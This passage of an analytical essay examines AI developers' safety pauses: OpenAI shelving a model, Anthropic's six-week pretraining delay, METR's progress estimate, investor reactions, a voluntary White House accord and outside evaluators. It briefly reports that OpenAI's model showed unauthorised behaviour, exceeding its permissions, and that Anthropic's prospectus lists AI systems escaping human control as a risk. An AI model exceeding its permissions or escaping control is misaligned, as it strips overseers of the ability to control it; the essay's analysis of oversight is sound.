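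OpenAI's shelved release is stronger evidence of restraint, because the company had planned to sell the model within weeks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI acted on a warning from its own tests before the public had the model, as an adaptive manager should. It is less clear whether another company given such a warning would do the same, since OpenAI's decision did not rest on a published numerical limit.

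### The six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of precaution, because Amodei says no incident or specific concern prompted it. He moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Scripps News also reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei spoke of "costly delays".

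*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay therefore has a review date, as a good adaptive plan should, but Anthropic itself will judge whether it has made enough progress.

The delay is also short given how fast the work is moving. A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought help from AI was much of the reason. At double speed, a company that loses six weeks of a year still makes as much progress in the other 46 as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. The true loss is probably smaller, because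 researchers can do other work while pretraining is on hold.

METR's estimate is close to one of Anthropic's thresholds, which counts a model as "highly capable" if AI progress has doubled, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Unlike METR's measure, Anthropic's covers AI abilities in general and compares them with the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI. In July Anthropic specified that a constant pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Still, the estimate seems a good reason to ask whether the threshold is near. Amodei said the company delayed because it wanted to meet a higher standard of safety, so the public learned little about how close it was to a point where its policy might require it to wait.

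### Competitors and investors

Amodei calls six weeks substantial, and it is about 12% to 23% of the usual American lead over China. This supports his claim that the delay is a real disadvantage, but it also shows that a company can slow down somewhat without the US losing its whole lead, which weakens the case that companies have no duty to pause. The competitive argument is much stronger against a year-long halt.

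Investors are a newer source of pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest flotation on record. The market valued the company at $2 trillion on the first day and at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the flotation, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. Shareholders evidently didn't punish him for it, but the shares had fallen a long way and may have been recovering for other reasons. One day's trading also can't show how investors would react to a delay that cost a year's sales.

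Anthropic had to warn buyers of the risks before its flotation. The National reports that the company's prospectus lists risks ranging from cyberattacks and biological weapons to powerful systems escaping human control. The prospectus is evidence that Anthropic takes these dangers seriously enough to disclose them to people who might sue, but disclosure doesn't limit the dangers. It protects investors, who can then choose whether to buy, but gives no such choice to the people an escaped system might harm.

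### Checks from outside

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could catch a company that ignored its own rules. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation.

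Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access similar to an employee's, could do more. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. They could see test results before a release, when a warning is still useful, and could tell whether a company had changed a threshold without announcing it. METR's review shows that invited outsiders can publish an awkward finding. But if evaluators can't stop dangerous work themselves, they must still rely on the company or public pressure to stop it.

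Anthropic's policy has other, similarly limited checks. It requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. At least 200 employees must see the complete report, and staff can report violations anonymously. The board and the Trust must both approve any decision to go ahead that Anthropic justifies partly by the risk rivals already pose. Since April, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. These measures make it harder to hide a bad decision. Mengesha and colleagues think voluntary restraint needs both verification and enforcement to withstand commercial pressure, and companies have so far accepted more verification than enforcement. Amodei himself says voluntary commitments are not enough, because one company that ignored the standards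 could endanger everyone.

### What would have happened otherwise

Without the companies' original schedules, outsiders can't tell how much difference the stops made or whether stopping went against the companies' commercial interests. Anthropic might have needed part of the six weeks to move its work to the new clusters anyway. OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing a model that exceeded its permissions, so it may have had a commercial reason for its decision as well as a safety one.

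Frontier developers are too few to compare the way economists compared Japanese regions after Fukushima, and they watch and imitate one another. Companies also announce the pauses they take but rarely the ones they consider and reject, so a list of known pauses can't show how often a company saw a similar warning and carried on.

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence by recording each planned training run and release date, and every warning that staff raised. Researchers could later count how many warnings led to delays and how long those delays lasted. They could also check whether companies stopped less often when a rival was about to release a better model, which would test the competitive argument more fairly than any evidence now public.
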